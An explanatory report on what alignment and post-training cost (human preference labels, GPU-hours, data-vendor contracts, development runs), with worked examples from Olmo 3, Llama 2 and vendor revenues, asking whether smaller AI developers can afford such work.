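# What alignment training costs, and whether smaller AI developers can afford it

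## How alignment training works and what has to be paid for

In alignment training, a developer tries to make a language model behave as intended, which includes answering the user's question, being honest and refusing dangerous requests. It follows pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Pretraining produces a base model, and all later training is called post-training. A good part of post-training consists of alignment methods, which steer the model's behaviour, and the rest is meant to make the model more capable.

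Alignment training requires human judgement, computing power, adversarial testing and skilled engineers' time. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that the teams behind leading models have tens to hundreds of people and spend millions of dollars on data and computing. Whether a university lab or a start-up can do comparable work depends on which of these resources it has to buy and how much of each.

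### From base model to assistant

A base model only continues text. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about senators, plant-breeding treaties and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the non-profit lab Ai2 made by post-training that base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

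The first step towards the second kind of answer is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to imitate those responses by predicting them token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The developer pays for the example answers, a fairly modest number of GPU-hours (one graphics processor used for one hour) and engineers' time for choosing and filtering prompts. People wrote the examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for the field. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a conversation between Lambert and Timbers as both were leaving Ai2, Lambert says that current recipes, so far as anyone outside can tell, use little human demonstration data. A stronger model often writes the answers instead. Training on another model's outputs or token probabilities is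 called distillation.

Imitation shows the model what to write but never what to avoid. Preference training adds this information through preference data, records of which of two or more answers to a prompt someone judged better. Part of the appeal is economic, because people can pick the better of two answers long before they can write the better one, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the book. Developers mainly pay for labels, one per comparison, from human annotators or from a judge model that compares answers in a person's place. Labels and scores from a judge model are known as AI feedback.

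### How a comparison becomes a training signal

An annotator reads a prompt with two answers and marks which is better, and often by how much. Anthropic's early Claude data used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, so annotators had to choose one answer. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer the annotator chose.

Those pairs train a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. The link between pairs and numbers is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

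P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator will choose A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is 0.31, and the update widens the gap between the scores in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model gave to B. If the annotator chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and the update narrows the gap in proportion to 0.73. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, because the penalty depends only on the difference between the scores.

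If the reward model already predicts a comparison with 95% confidence and the prediction turns out right, the label barely changes the model but costs as much as any other. The model learns more from pairs it is uncertain about. Some of those pairs are uncertain because annotators disagree about them, so a developer may have to pay several people to judge the same pair.

The formula also assumes that a single number can represent what people want. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match their preferences. Lambert also notes that preferences drift during labelling and depend on how the question is framed, and that one score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste. Collecting more labels reduces the noise in that score but does not make it an adequate measure of what people want.

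Some labels cost almost nothing. To teach a model to follow a formatting instruction, a developer can prompt it once with the instruction and once without, then label the answer that complies as the preferred one. A few lines of code can check whether an answer complies. Lambert reports that in narrow domains like this, such pairs can work better than pairs that someone judged for quality.

### Reinforcement learning and red-teaming

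Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to earn high scores from a reward model built on human preferences. The model being trained writes answers to a batch of prompts. Each such answer is a rollout. The reward model scores the rollouts, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. The usual objective is to maximise

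r(x, y) − β × KL

averaged over prompts x and answers y. KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. Without that second term the model tends to find answers that score well and read badly, because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. If the preferences came from a judge model, the same procedure is called RLAIF.

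The main expense at this step is GPU-hours. Generating rollouts is slow, and the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting model have to run alongside the model being trained. Lambert says RLHF takes far more compute, data and time than instruction fine-tuning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids most of this by training directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

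Rollouts are the clearest example of on-policy data, which is made from the outputs of the model being trained or a closely related one. A developer can download existing preference data for free, but it compares answers written by other models and contains their mistakes. On-policy data also becomes outdated as the model changes. Meta took Llama 3 through six rounds of reward modelling, filtering, SFT and DPO, each starting from the best models of the previous round. A developer who wants fresh comparisons in every round has to pay for labelling each time.

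Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a known answer to a mathematics problem or a test that a program must pass. This removes almost all of the cost of labels, but developers must pay for engineers to build the checks and for more GPU-hours. Ai2 coined the term in 2024 with Tülu 3, whose training sequence was SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, RLVR grew from a minor final step into the main part of many training recipes. In 2026, several developers also train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and code, then distil them into one general model using the general model's own rollouts.

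Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It comes last in the standard account, though careful developers do it throughout. The developer pays for testers or for computing time to run an attacking model, then pays engineers to turn the successful attacks into new training examples. Someone then has to test the model again.

### A cost equation

A simple sum covers all of these purchases:

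**Cost = (labels × price per label) + (final-run GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour × development multiplier) + testing + staff**

Judge-model calls go in the first term, as labels at a much lower price. The development multiplier is a project's total GPU-hours divided by those of its final training run. The total includes experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings. A multiplier of 5 means that the team used four GPU-hours on development for every one in the final run. Published costs that cover only the final run can be badly misleading because they omit this development work.

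Model size affects the terms differently. A comparison costs the same to label whether the model has seven billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) or seventy billion, at least until the model's answers are so good that only experts can judge them. The amount of computing needed for the same amount of text grows roughly in proportion to the parameter count. The figures in this table are invented to show how the sum works.

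| Term | Assumption | Smaller model | Model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 20,000 at $5 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Computing | 2,000 final-run GPU-hours for the smaller model, at $2, multiplier 5 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Testing | One outside exercise | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Staff | Two engineers for six months, $200,000 a year each | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | | $350,000 | $530,000 |

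With these numbers, a judge model at one cent a label would cut the first line to $200 and reduce the smaller project's total bill by more than a quarter, while a free training algorithm would reduce it by less than 6%. For the larger model, the free algorithm would save more than the judge model.

Developers have to pay some fixed costs up front. Lambert outlines a typical human-data contract of about $500,000, in which the buyer discards much of the first batches while the two sides work out what they want. A team also needs a working post-training recipe before it can use the data. Staff costs are only roughly fixed, because they grow with the complexity of the recipe, though not with parameter count.

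### The price of a GPU-hour

GPU rental prices have changed so much that dollar figures from different years aren't comparable. The composite index for the H100, the Nvidia chip usually used for comparisons, was $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Pricing every H100 GPU-hour at $2 makes it possible to compare projects.

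Two dollars an hour was a fair price for a committed buyer at the start of 2026, but it is now too low. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts rose from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. In mid-October 2026, completed rentals from specialist cloud companies averaged $2.74, while the median advertised on-demand price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The gap is only a rough guide to what a small buyer overpays, because the two figures come from different samples and the second covers just 36 listings. By 28 November, an implied rental price had reached $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

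At late-2026 prices, any computing bill calculated at the $2 rate would therefore be 40 to 50% higher, or about 75% higher for a buyer paying the advertised price. In the invented example, a rate of $2.95 adds less than 3% to the smaller project's total and about 18% to the larger one's. The direction of prices is less certain than these figures suggest, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

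Small buyers probably fare worse than the averages suggest. According to SemiAnalysis records, on-demand H100 capacity had sold out by February 2026, leaving longer contracts that typically require a quarter of the money in advance. 潘's Chinese-language account of the price rises, *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏*, finds that small and medium customers who rent on demand are the most exposed, and adds that cloud companies may steer scarce servers to their large clients. A lab that needs eight chips for two weeks may struggle to get them at any of the prices above.

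The price of tokens, which developers pay to use finished models, fell sharply during 2026 while GPU rents rose. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers who call a judge model through a paid service buy tokens, so AI feedback has become cheaper relative to the reinforcement learning that uses it, and a 2024 comparison of the two costs will no longer hold.

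### Three kinds of smaller developer

Smaller developers face quite different costs. The largest group probably adapts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and train further. A start-up building a legal assistant can start with a model that has already been through the whole training sequence and benefit from the alignment work already done. It can keep computing costs down by choosing a small model or by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Testing costs don't fall in the same way, because further training can change behaviour that the original developer had already checked.

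A company that trains mid-sized models from scratch pays for pretraining, which the equation doesn't include, and then for every step of post-training. Its development multiplier is usually high because its base model is new and nobody has published settings for it. Staff are also a major cost. But the company has a product to sell and can spread the fixed costs over several models.

Academic and non-profit labs may have donated or shared computing, which would make their GPU costs lower than market prices imply, but they face other limits. Human-data contracts often forbid the buyer to release some of the data, according to Lambert. A lab whose purpose is open research therefore has much less reason to buy it. Lambert also told Interconnects listeners that post-training Olmo 3, the reasoning model that Ai2 released in late 2025, pushed against the limits of what the lab could coordinate,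 and that its recipe stayed simple partly for that reason. Companies can give each specialist model to a separate team, which Ai2 could not have done even with cheaper GPU-hours. The categories also overlap, since Ai2 adapted Meta's weights for Tülu 3 and trained Olmo from scratch.

### The attribution problem

A post-training budget covers both capability and alignment, and there is no standard way to divide it between the two. RLVR on mathematics and code is clearly capability spending, since it makes a model better at those subjects and a developer with no interest in safety would still pay for it. Preference training is harder to classify because a single comparison may reward an answer for being correct, for being polite and for declining to help with a crime. Lambert describes preference training as mostly a matter of style and subtle human preference, with a smaller gain in capability.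 The complaint in Lambert's lecture is that RLHF began as a way to align models with human preferences but in practice has become a way to make them effective.

The cost of alignment can occasionally be partly separated from the cost of making a model more useful. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, so in principle someone could have priced the labels behind each. But Meta used both reward models in the same reinforcement learning runs, which makes the cost of those runs harder to divide. Helpfulness training also serves both purposes, since a model that follows instructions is more useful and behaves more as its developer intends.

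Total post-training spending is therefore an upper bound on the cost of alignment, and for the reasoning models of 2026 it is probably far above the actual cost. A closer estimate would be the amount the developer would save by dropping the safety prompts, refusal examples and red-teaming while keeping everything else. That may be a small sum for a company that already runs the full post-training sequence to make its product sell. But a lab with no reward model, no reinforcement learning code and nobody who has used either has to pay for most of that apparatus before it can start safety training by RLHF, so its alignment cost is much closer to the total.

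## Market records: what human judgement costs and who can buy it

The price of a label is the hardest number in the cost equation to find, because developers almost never publish what they pay data vendors, the companies that recruit and manage people to write, rate or check training data. The available evidence is practitioners' estimates, job advertisements and financial documents that vendors have shown to investors. These sources show roughly what human judgement sells for and who buys it, but not how much any batch of labels improved a model's behaviour.

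### The price of a comparison

Lambert's *The state of post-training in 2025* (Interconnects, January 2025) estimates that a preference point, meaning one judged comparison, costs $5 to $20. Lambert's textbook chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation* puts the 2026 price of human judgement at about $1 or more per prompt, and sometimes above $10. A judge model's label costs less than a cent.

The two estimates don't necessarily mean that prices fell between the two dates. Both are round numbers from one well-placed person, their ranges overlap, and a prompt is not quite the same unit as a comparison. The safest estimate is $1 to $20 per human comparison, depending on how long the answers are and who judges them.

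| Price per comparison | 100,000 comparisons | The same with three annotators per pair | Comparisons that $500,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100,000 | $300,000 | 500,000 |
| $5 | $500,000 | $1.5 million | 100,000 |
| $10 | $1 million | $3 million | 50,000 |
| $20 | $2 million | $6 million | 25,000 |

Large developers have bought far more than 100,000 preference pairs. Meta used 1.4 million for Llama 2 in 2023, which would have cost $7 million at $5 each or $28 million at $20. Lambert guesses that all of Llama 2's post-training cost $10–20 million, so Meta probably paid well under $14 a pair.

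### Hourly pay and the vendor's share

Advertised pay is a check on these estimates. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* collects vacancies from dozens of vendors. On 5 December 2026, the median rate it listed was $50 an hour, with a typical range of $35 to $150.

Specialists can earn much more, depending on the vendor. *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs lists a median for medicine and nursing of $180 an hour at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible. Medians range from $20 to $141 for law and from $30 to $110 for software. Vendors hire in different countries, which explains some of the spread, but even among jobs open to US residents, the median for law, medicine and finance was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys and $170 for condensed-matter physicists, according to PYMNTS's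 *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

Developers pay more than the worker receives. Mercor, a San Francisco vendor founded in 2023, passes about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information. The summary gets one growth figure wrong, so the share needs a second source. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor was paying contractors more than $4 million a day in August 2026, or roughly $1.5 billion a year. That is 73% of Mercor's annualised revenue in June, which the investment-research firm Sacra puts at $2 billion. Mercor was growing fast, so its revenue was probably higher by August and the share closer to two-thirds.

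At that share the client pays about 1.5 times the worker's rate, although other vendors may keep more or less. A worker paid $50 an hour costs the developer $75, so $1 buys 48 seconds of work, $5 buys four minutes and $20 buys sixteen. Four minutes is enough to read and compare two medium-length answers, but 48 seconds probably isn't, which suggests that $1 labels involve lower-paid workers or very short answers.

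Lambert's range therefore looks about right for generalists and too low for specialists. A doctor paid $180 an hour costs the developer $270 an hour, so a ten-minute comparison of two answers about drug interactions costs $45. At that price, 100,000 comparisons would cost $4.5 million. So the price of a label can rise as models improve, even if nobody's hourly rate changes.

### Six weeks with a data vendor

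Lambert's *Preference Data* goes step by step through the $500,000 contract mentioned earlier. That contract counts as small in this market, but it is more than the whole budget of the smaller project in the invented example above.

First the two sides agree on long written instructions for the annotators, covering priorities and awkward cases. Outsiders rarely see these instructions. OpenAI published its own for InstructGPT and later deleted them, and Lambert has put a recovered copy online. The buyer also needs a model ready to produce the answers that annotators will compare.

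Data then arrives in weekly batches for about six weeks. In the early weeks, the buyer trains on each batch, checks how its evaluation results changed and tells the vendor what to adjust. By week four or five, the data should be visibly improving the model, and the buyer hopes for the biggest gains from the last deliveries.

Discarding early batches raises the price of each comparison the buyer keeps. If the buyer throws out half of the first three batches and keeps the rest, it loses a quarter of what it paid for, and a $5 comparison effectively costs $6.67. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never reached a final model, and treats this as a normal cost of business.

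A team without a working training pipeline wastes even more. If it takes three weeks to get the data into its reward model, half the contract is over before it can tell the vendor what is wrong, and some of the comparisons may already be out of date. Lambert describes first-time buyers who reach the last weeks without any clear improvement and have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model they don't trust. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, so a bad early batch would have been a small part of the whole. A lab that can afford only one contract may spend most of the money learning how to buy the data.

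Written demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning are easier to buy because they don't depend on the current state of the model, so the buyer can take longer to collect them.

### Barriers other than price

A budget of $500,000 doesn't guarantee prompt service from a vendor. Vendors can organise only so many qualified people, and Lambert compares getting access to them with getting Nvidia's newest chips, because both depend partly on whom the buyer knows. Vendors give priority to large orders and to new customers who have an influential name or might place large orders later. A small lab with a strong reputation can benefit, since vendors want it on their client list and often discount the first batches, but an unknown start-up with the same budget may have to wait.

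Scheduling is another difficulty. A buyer who wants comparisons in mathematics or programming has to book weeks ahead, because vendors plan their workforce much as AI labs schedule their computing clusters. If the model isn't ready in time, the buyer can't always postpone the work. A large developer can usually give the annotators another model or another task, but a small one may have nothing else for them to do.

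Contracts are also hard to enforce. Lambert reports that some vendors didn't deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Such threats are presumably less effective from a university lab than from Google.

Buyers can at least occasionally publish the data despite the usual terms against it. Lambert's former team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, commissioned and released a set of human-written demonstrations called No Robots. Ai2, however, bought no human data for Tülu 3.

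Companies with popular products can collect preferences from their users without paying annotators. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and many applications have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some companies train on these clicks, while others only use them to compare models. A developer with a few hundred users gets very little of this feedback. Users' judgements also have market value. Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two models, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months of launching a testing service for companies, according to Lambert.

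### What vendors earn and what they sell

Most of the money in this market comes from large developers. Surge AI took in more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale AI $870 million, as Vinn and Hu (2025) reported for Reuters. Google and OpenAI were among Surge's clients.

Mercor's accounts give the clearest picture of who buys human judgement. Its gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on, and around $55 million came from all other customers. Mercor's top customers include newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the 91% didn't all come from giants.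 Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October.

Mercor forecasts that foundation-model companies will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, according to 茄子, as it sells more to start-ups and large businesses that want to test and adapt their own models. This might make it easier for smaller developers to buy its services. But the forecast comes from material for investors, who worry about a vendor that relies on a few big customers, so Mercor has a reason to be optimistic.

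The Chinese market looks much smaller from outside. The Information's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* puts that vendor's orders at $30 million. Chinese developers may buy less human data or do more of the labelling themselves, and one vendor's orders aren't enough to tell which. Mercor apparently sees room for growth, since The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company wants Chinese model developers as customers.

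It is much less clear how much of this revenue pays for alignment. Most of it probably doesn't buy comparisons. Mercor's first-half revenue alone would have paid for about 31 million comparisons at $20 each, over twenty times the number Meta used for Llama 2.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) shows more clearly what the money buys. It follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, through two Mercor projects. On the first, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. The project ended without warning a few days after Katya joined. On the second, the job was to rate real users' chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions, which is much closer to traditional preference labelling.

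A rubric is a list of criteria, like the one in Katya's first project. A judge model can mark any number of rollouts against it, so developers can use reinforcement learning for tasks such as financial analysis, where no automatic test can show whether an answer is good. Rubrics are expensive to write. At $45 an hour, the starting rate in the advertisement that first led Katya to Mercor, three hours of work would cost the client about $200. But developers can still use a rubric after the model has changed, whereas a comparison only ranks two particular answers.

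Developers also buy training environments, simulated software in which a model practises tasks and gets automatic feedback. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs them, in July 2026.

No vendor seems to publish how its revenue divides between these products and preference or safety labels. Even a breakdown by product wouldn't separate the two, because a rubric can serve both purposes. Lambert reproduces instructions for writing science rubrics that treat safety checks as essential, so an answer that fails one is invalid however good the rest of it is. Vendor revenue is therefore at best a loose upper limit on what developers spend on human judgement for alignment.

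### Does labelling cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as marginal training compute, which covers only the final training runs. They divided the total estimated revenue of major vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, by the reported computing costs of leading models released that year, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2.

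The two sides of this ratio don't cover the same work. Vendors' revenue includes data for models that nobody released, data for testing rather than training, and sales to customers who made none of the models on the list. The computing side leaves out experiments and failed runs. A rough correction is

adjusted ratio = 3.1 × s / m

where s is the share of vendor revenue that paid for training data for the listed models and m is the development multiplier. If all the revenue counts, a multiplier of 3.1 is enough to make labelling and computing equal. If half of it counts and the multiplier is 3, labelling costs about half as much as computing.

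Other corrections would raise the ratio. Zhu and Kang's computing costs cover the training of whole models, including pretraining, while most human data goes into post-training. Zhu and Kang also leave out annotators whom developers employ directly. Since nobody outside the companies knows s or m, the estimate supports the claim that human data had become a major expense by 2024, but not that it cost more than computing.

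Zhu and Kang's growth figure is harder to defend. They say labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, mostly because of Mercor. But Surge and Scale alone took in almost $1.9 billion in 2024, so an 88-fold rise would mean the whole group earned only a little over $20 million in 2023. Sacra puts Mercor's annualised revenue at the end of 2024 at $34.6 million, far too little to have moved the total that much. The 88 may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which a tiny, fast-growing company would dominate.

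Zhu and Kang also look at two models whose developers reported both the amount of data and the cost of computing. MiniMax-M1 is a reasoning model from a Chinese company, and SkyRL-SQL turns ordinary questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang assume a person would charge $100 to produce each training item. The last column gives the price at which labelling and computing would cost the same.

| Model | Items | Training compute | Labels at $100 each | Break-even price per item |
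|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 | $500,000 | $14 million (28 times compute) | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $360 | $60,000 (167 times compute) | $0.60 |

Both labelling figures are estimates, not records of spending. MiniMax gives no labelling costs, and Zhu and Kang say their price of $100 per item applies only if a person labelled the item, not if the developer distilled it from another model. That price is reasonable for expert work, because at $75 an hour it pays for 80 minutes, enough to write a hard problem and check the answer. It is at least five times too high for a preference comparison. Zhu and Kang note that if the true price were $10, labels would still cost about 3 times as much as computing in one case and 17 times as much in the other. With a development multiplier of 5, however, the break-even price for MiniMax-M1 rises to about $18, near the top of Lambert's range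 for comparisons.

Both models also learned from problems with checkable answers, which is mainly capability training, so they provide little direct evidence about the price of alignment. The SkyRL-SQL case does show how small a computing bill can be, which matters to anyone adapting a small model. Six hundred comparisons at $5 each would cost $3,000, more than eight times the cost of its final run. Even with a multiplier of 5 on the computing cost, the labels would cost more.

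### What shared human data saves

A smaller developer can avoid some of this expense by using human data that others have released. In 2023, the volunteer project OpenAssistant published about 161,000 messages in 35 languages, with quality ratings, from more than 13,500 contributors. Nvidia released HelpSteer2, with about 10,000 pairs of answers, and then HelpSteer3-Preference, with more than 40,000 comparisons covering general questions, science, programming and several languages. Lambert describes Nvidia's preference sets as the largest recent ones from human annotators.

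Replacing HelpSteer3's comparisons at $5 to $20 each would cost $200,000 to $800,000. A developer that uses the dataset also avoids the six-week contract, the queue and the discarded batches. Nvidia's licence allows commercial use, so a start-up can train on the data as freely as a university can.

The saving is greatest for supervised fine-tuning, because almost any base model can learn by imitating a good human-written answer. Preference data transfers less well. Suppose a start-up's legal assistant tends to invent court cases. Annotators for an open dataset compared answers from other models, perhaps none of which contained an invented case. A reward model trained on their choices would then have no examples of annotators rejecting one. It may even score invented cases highly, since a precise citation resembles the detailed, confident writing that annotators preferred elsewhere. Reinforcement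 learning would then make the assistant invent cases more often.

*RewardBench 2*, a 2025 test of reward models by Malik and colleagues at Ai2, found that a reward model's score predicted well how it would do at picking the best of several finished answers, but predicted the results of reinforcement learning less reliably. Those results suffered when the reward model and the model in training came from different base models, even if the reward model had scored well. Downloading the top-ranked reward model can therefore be a mistake.

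A smaller developer can fix part of this without buying labels by training its own reward model on an open dataset, starting from the same base as the model it wants to improve. This takes some GPU-hours. It doesn't add the missing comparisons, though, and open datasets have other gaps. HelpSteer2's annotators rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but didn't directly rate whether the model should have refused. Labels made for others also won't reflect a developer's own rules on medical or legal advice.

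The obvious compromise is to use open data for general behaviour and pay for a small number of comparisons of the model's own answers where mistakes matter most. Hiring annotators directly avoids the vendor's share and the queue. At five minutes each, 5,000 comparisons take about 417 hours, which would cost roughly $21,000 at the median advertised rate of $50 an hour. With lawyers at $141 an hour, the highest of the vendor medians for law, the same work would cost about $59,000. That figure covers only one round of labelling, and someone on the team still has to write the instructions, check the lawyers' work and settle their disagreements.

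## Published project accounts: how much computing power post-training uses

Some developers publish how many GPU-hours each stage of training took, so the evidence about computing is firmer than the evidence about the price of labels. The fullest accounts come from Ai2 and cover Olmo 3, which the lab trained in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out a long chain of reasoning first.

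Few developers publish how much computing power their post-training uses, and those that do decide for themselves which runs to count. GPU-hours also don't indicate whether the spending improved the model's behavior.

### The final runs of Olmo 3

In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) added up the computing power used for Olmo 3 to estimate the models' environmental impact. Morrison and Smith also worked on the models. The table shows the GPU-hours used in the final post-training runs of the 32B model.

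| Stage | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on direct answers | 647 | none |
| DPO | 775 | 661 |
| RLVR, writing rollouts | 2,853 | 68,500 |
| RLVR, training on them | 2,853 | 27,400 |
| Total | 7,128 | 96,561 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $14,000 | $193,000 |

At the late-November 2026 rate of $2.95, the totals would be $21,000 and $285,000. At the $2 rate, the 7B versions cost about $8,000 and $20,000, and the larger Instruct model's computing cost would cover only about 2,900 human comparisons at $5 each.

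These totals leave out the stages that Instruct and Think share. Before the two versions split, Ai2 fine-tuned the 32B model on worked reasoning examples in two runs with different learning rates (the size of each adjustment), then merged the results. Instruct went through this stage because it improved the model's mathematics and code without making its answers longer. The two runs took 18,070 GPU-hours, or $36,000, which brings the total to about $50,000 for Instruct and $229,000 for Think. These figures still leave out the base model, which took about 1.1 million GPU-hours, or $2.2 million, but anyone can now download it for free.

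The technical report *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) counts elapsed time instead. The first 32B Think model took 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s reserved for the project. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. Post-training took about nine of those days, or roughly $440,000. A reserved cluster costs the same when a job crashes or a finished model is waiting for evaluation, and both happened. The team lost at least a day of reinforcement learning to instability, and DPO tests that needed about 18 hours of computing stretched over several days. A small lab that rents a cluster by the month will also pay for this lost time, so its bill will be closer to the cost of the elapsed time than to the cost of its successful runs alone.

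The two accounts don't match exactly. Morrison and colleagues' figure for Think equals about 18 days of reinforcement learning on the 224 GPUs that Ai2 used. Ettinger and colleagues describe about five days for the first release and another 21 for an improved version, Olmo 3.1. Running 224 GPUs for all 26 days would cost about $280,000, so the $193,000 estimate could be too low by nearly a third.

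### Why rollouts cost so much

During reinforcement learning, the Think models generated rollouts that averaged more than 10,000 tokens and could be as long as 32,768. A model has to generate the tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it. Training on a finished answer is faster because the GPUs can process all its tokens at once.

Ai2 used 20 servers, with eight GPUs each, to generate rollouts for the 32B model and eight servers to train on them. The training GPUs still spent about 75% of their time waiting. In one run that Ettinger and colleagues call broadly representative, training took only 125 of each step's roughly 1,000 seconds. At that 75% rate, the GPUs spent about 20,500 of Think's 27,400 training GPU-hours waiting, which cost $41,000.

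Ai2 couldn't simply take GPUs away from training, because the training GPUs' combined memory had to hold the model and everything needed to update it, though Ettinger and colleagues suspect a better arrangement was possible. Adding more GPUs for rollouts wouldn't have fully solved the problem, since a few very long answers can hold up a whole batch.

Instruct writes much shorter answers than Think and trained for fewer steps, so its reinforcement learning processed 564 million tokens, compared with 18.7 billion for Think. Morrison and colleagues put Think's energy use at 17 times Instruct's. The difference in rental cost would be smaller, about 13.5 times, because idle GPUs use less electricity but cost just as much to rent. Without reinforcement learning, the stages specific to Instruct would have cost less than $3,000.

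Better software greatly reduced the computing these runs needed. An early 7B reasoning run took 14 days on nine servers to go through its data once. After Ai2 rewrote the system, the same amount of data took seven days on five servers, which cut the GPU-hours by 72%. One change was to start a new answer as soon as another finished, because waiting for the whole batch could waste up to 54% of the computing. A second change, updating the model while it was still writing answers, helped even more. Ai2 has published the code, so other labs can get these savings without repeating the engineering.

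### How much of the computing went on alignment

The expensive reinforcement learning made the Think model better at following users' instructions. On IFBench, a test of precise instructions that differ from those used in training, the 32B model scored 34.4 after DPO and 47.6 after the first release's reinforcement learning. The additional 21 days of reinforcement learning, which cost about $226,000, raised its score to 68.1. The Instruct model's much cheaper reinforcement learning raised its score only from 36.3 to 39.7.

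The same runs also trained the model on mathematics and programming, which made up about half of the roughly 105,000 prompts. The rest covered instruction-following and general chat, and none of the listed sources is a safety dataset. The DPO data does include safety prompts, about 12,000 of 200,000. A proportional share of the 661 GPU-hours for Think's DPO run is about 39 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $80.

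The $80 isn't the whole cost of safety training, because Ai2 also used safety examples in supervised fine-tuning. Still, the figure suggests that safety training adds very little to the computing bill of a lab already running the other stages. The computing records don't show whether 12,000 prompts are enough to make a model safe.

### The cost of finding the recipe

Morrison and colleagues also counted development runs. The table covers both model sizes and both versions, and its last column gives the development multiplier.

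| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Share spent on development | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| SFT | 299,635 | 21,293 | 92.9% | 14 |
| DPO | 67,269 | 1,947 | 97.1% | 35 |
| RL, training | 503,049 | 35,605 | 92.9% | 14 |
| RL, writing rollouts | 909,581 | 79,537 | 91.3% | 11 |

Post-training took about 1.78 million GPU-hours, or $3.56 million at $2 an hour. The final runs account for only $277,000 of that, so the multiplier for all of post-training is about 13. The invented budget at the start used a multiplier of 5. With a multiplier of 13, computing for its larger model would cost $520,000 instead of $200,000 and become by far the project's biggest expense.

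DPO has the highest multiplier because the final runs were tiny and the team tried many versions of the data and settings. It still cost only about $135,000 in total. Reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU-hours ($2.8 million), or 17% of the computing Ai2 used for Olmo 3, excluding synthetic data generation.

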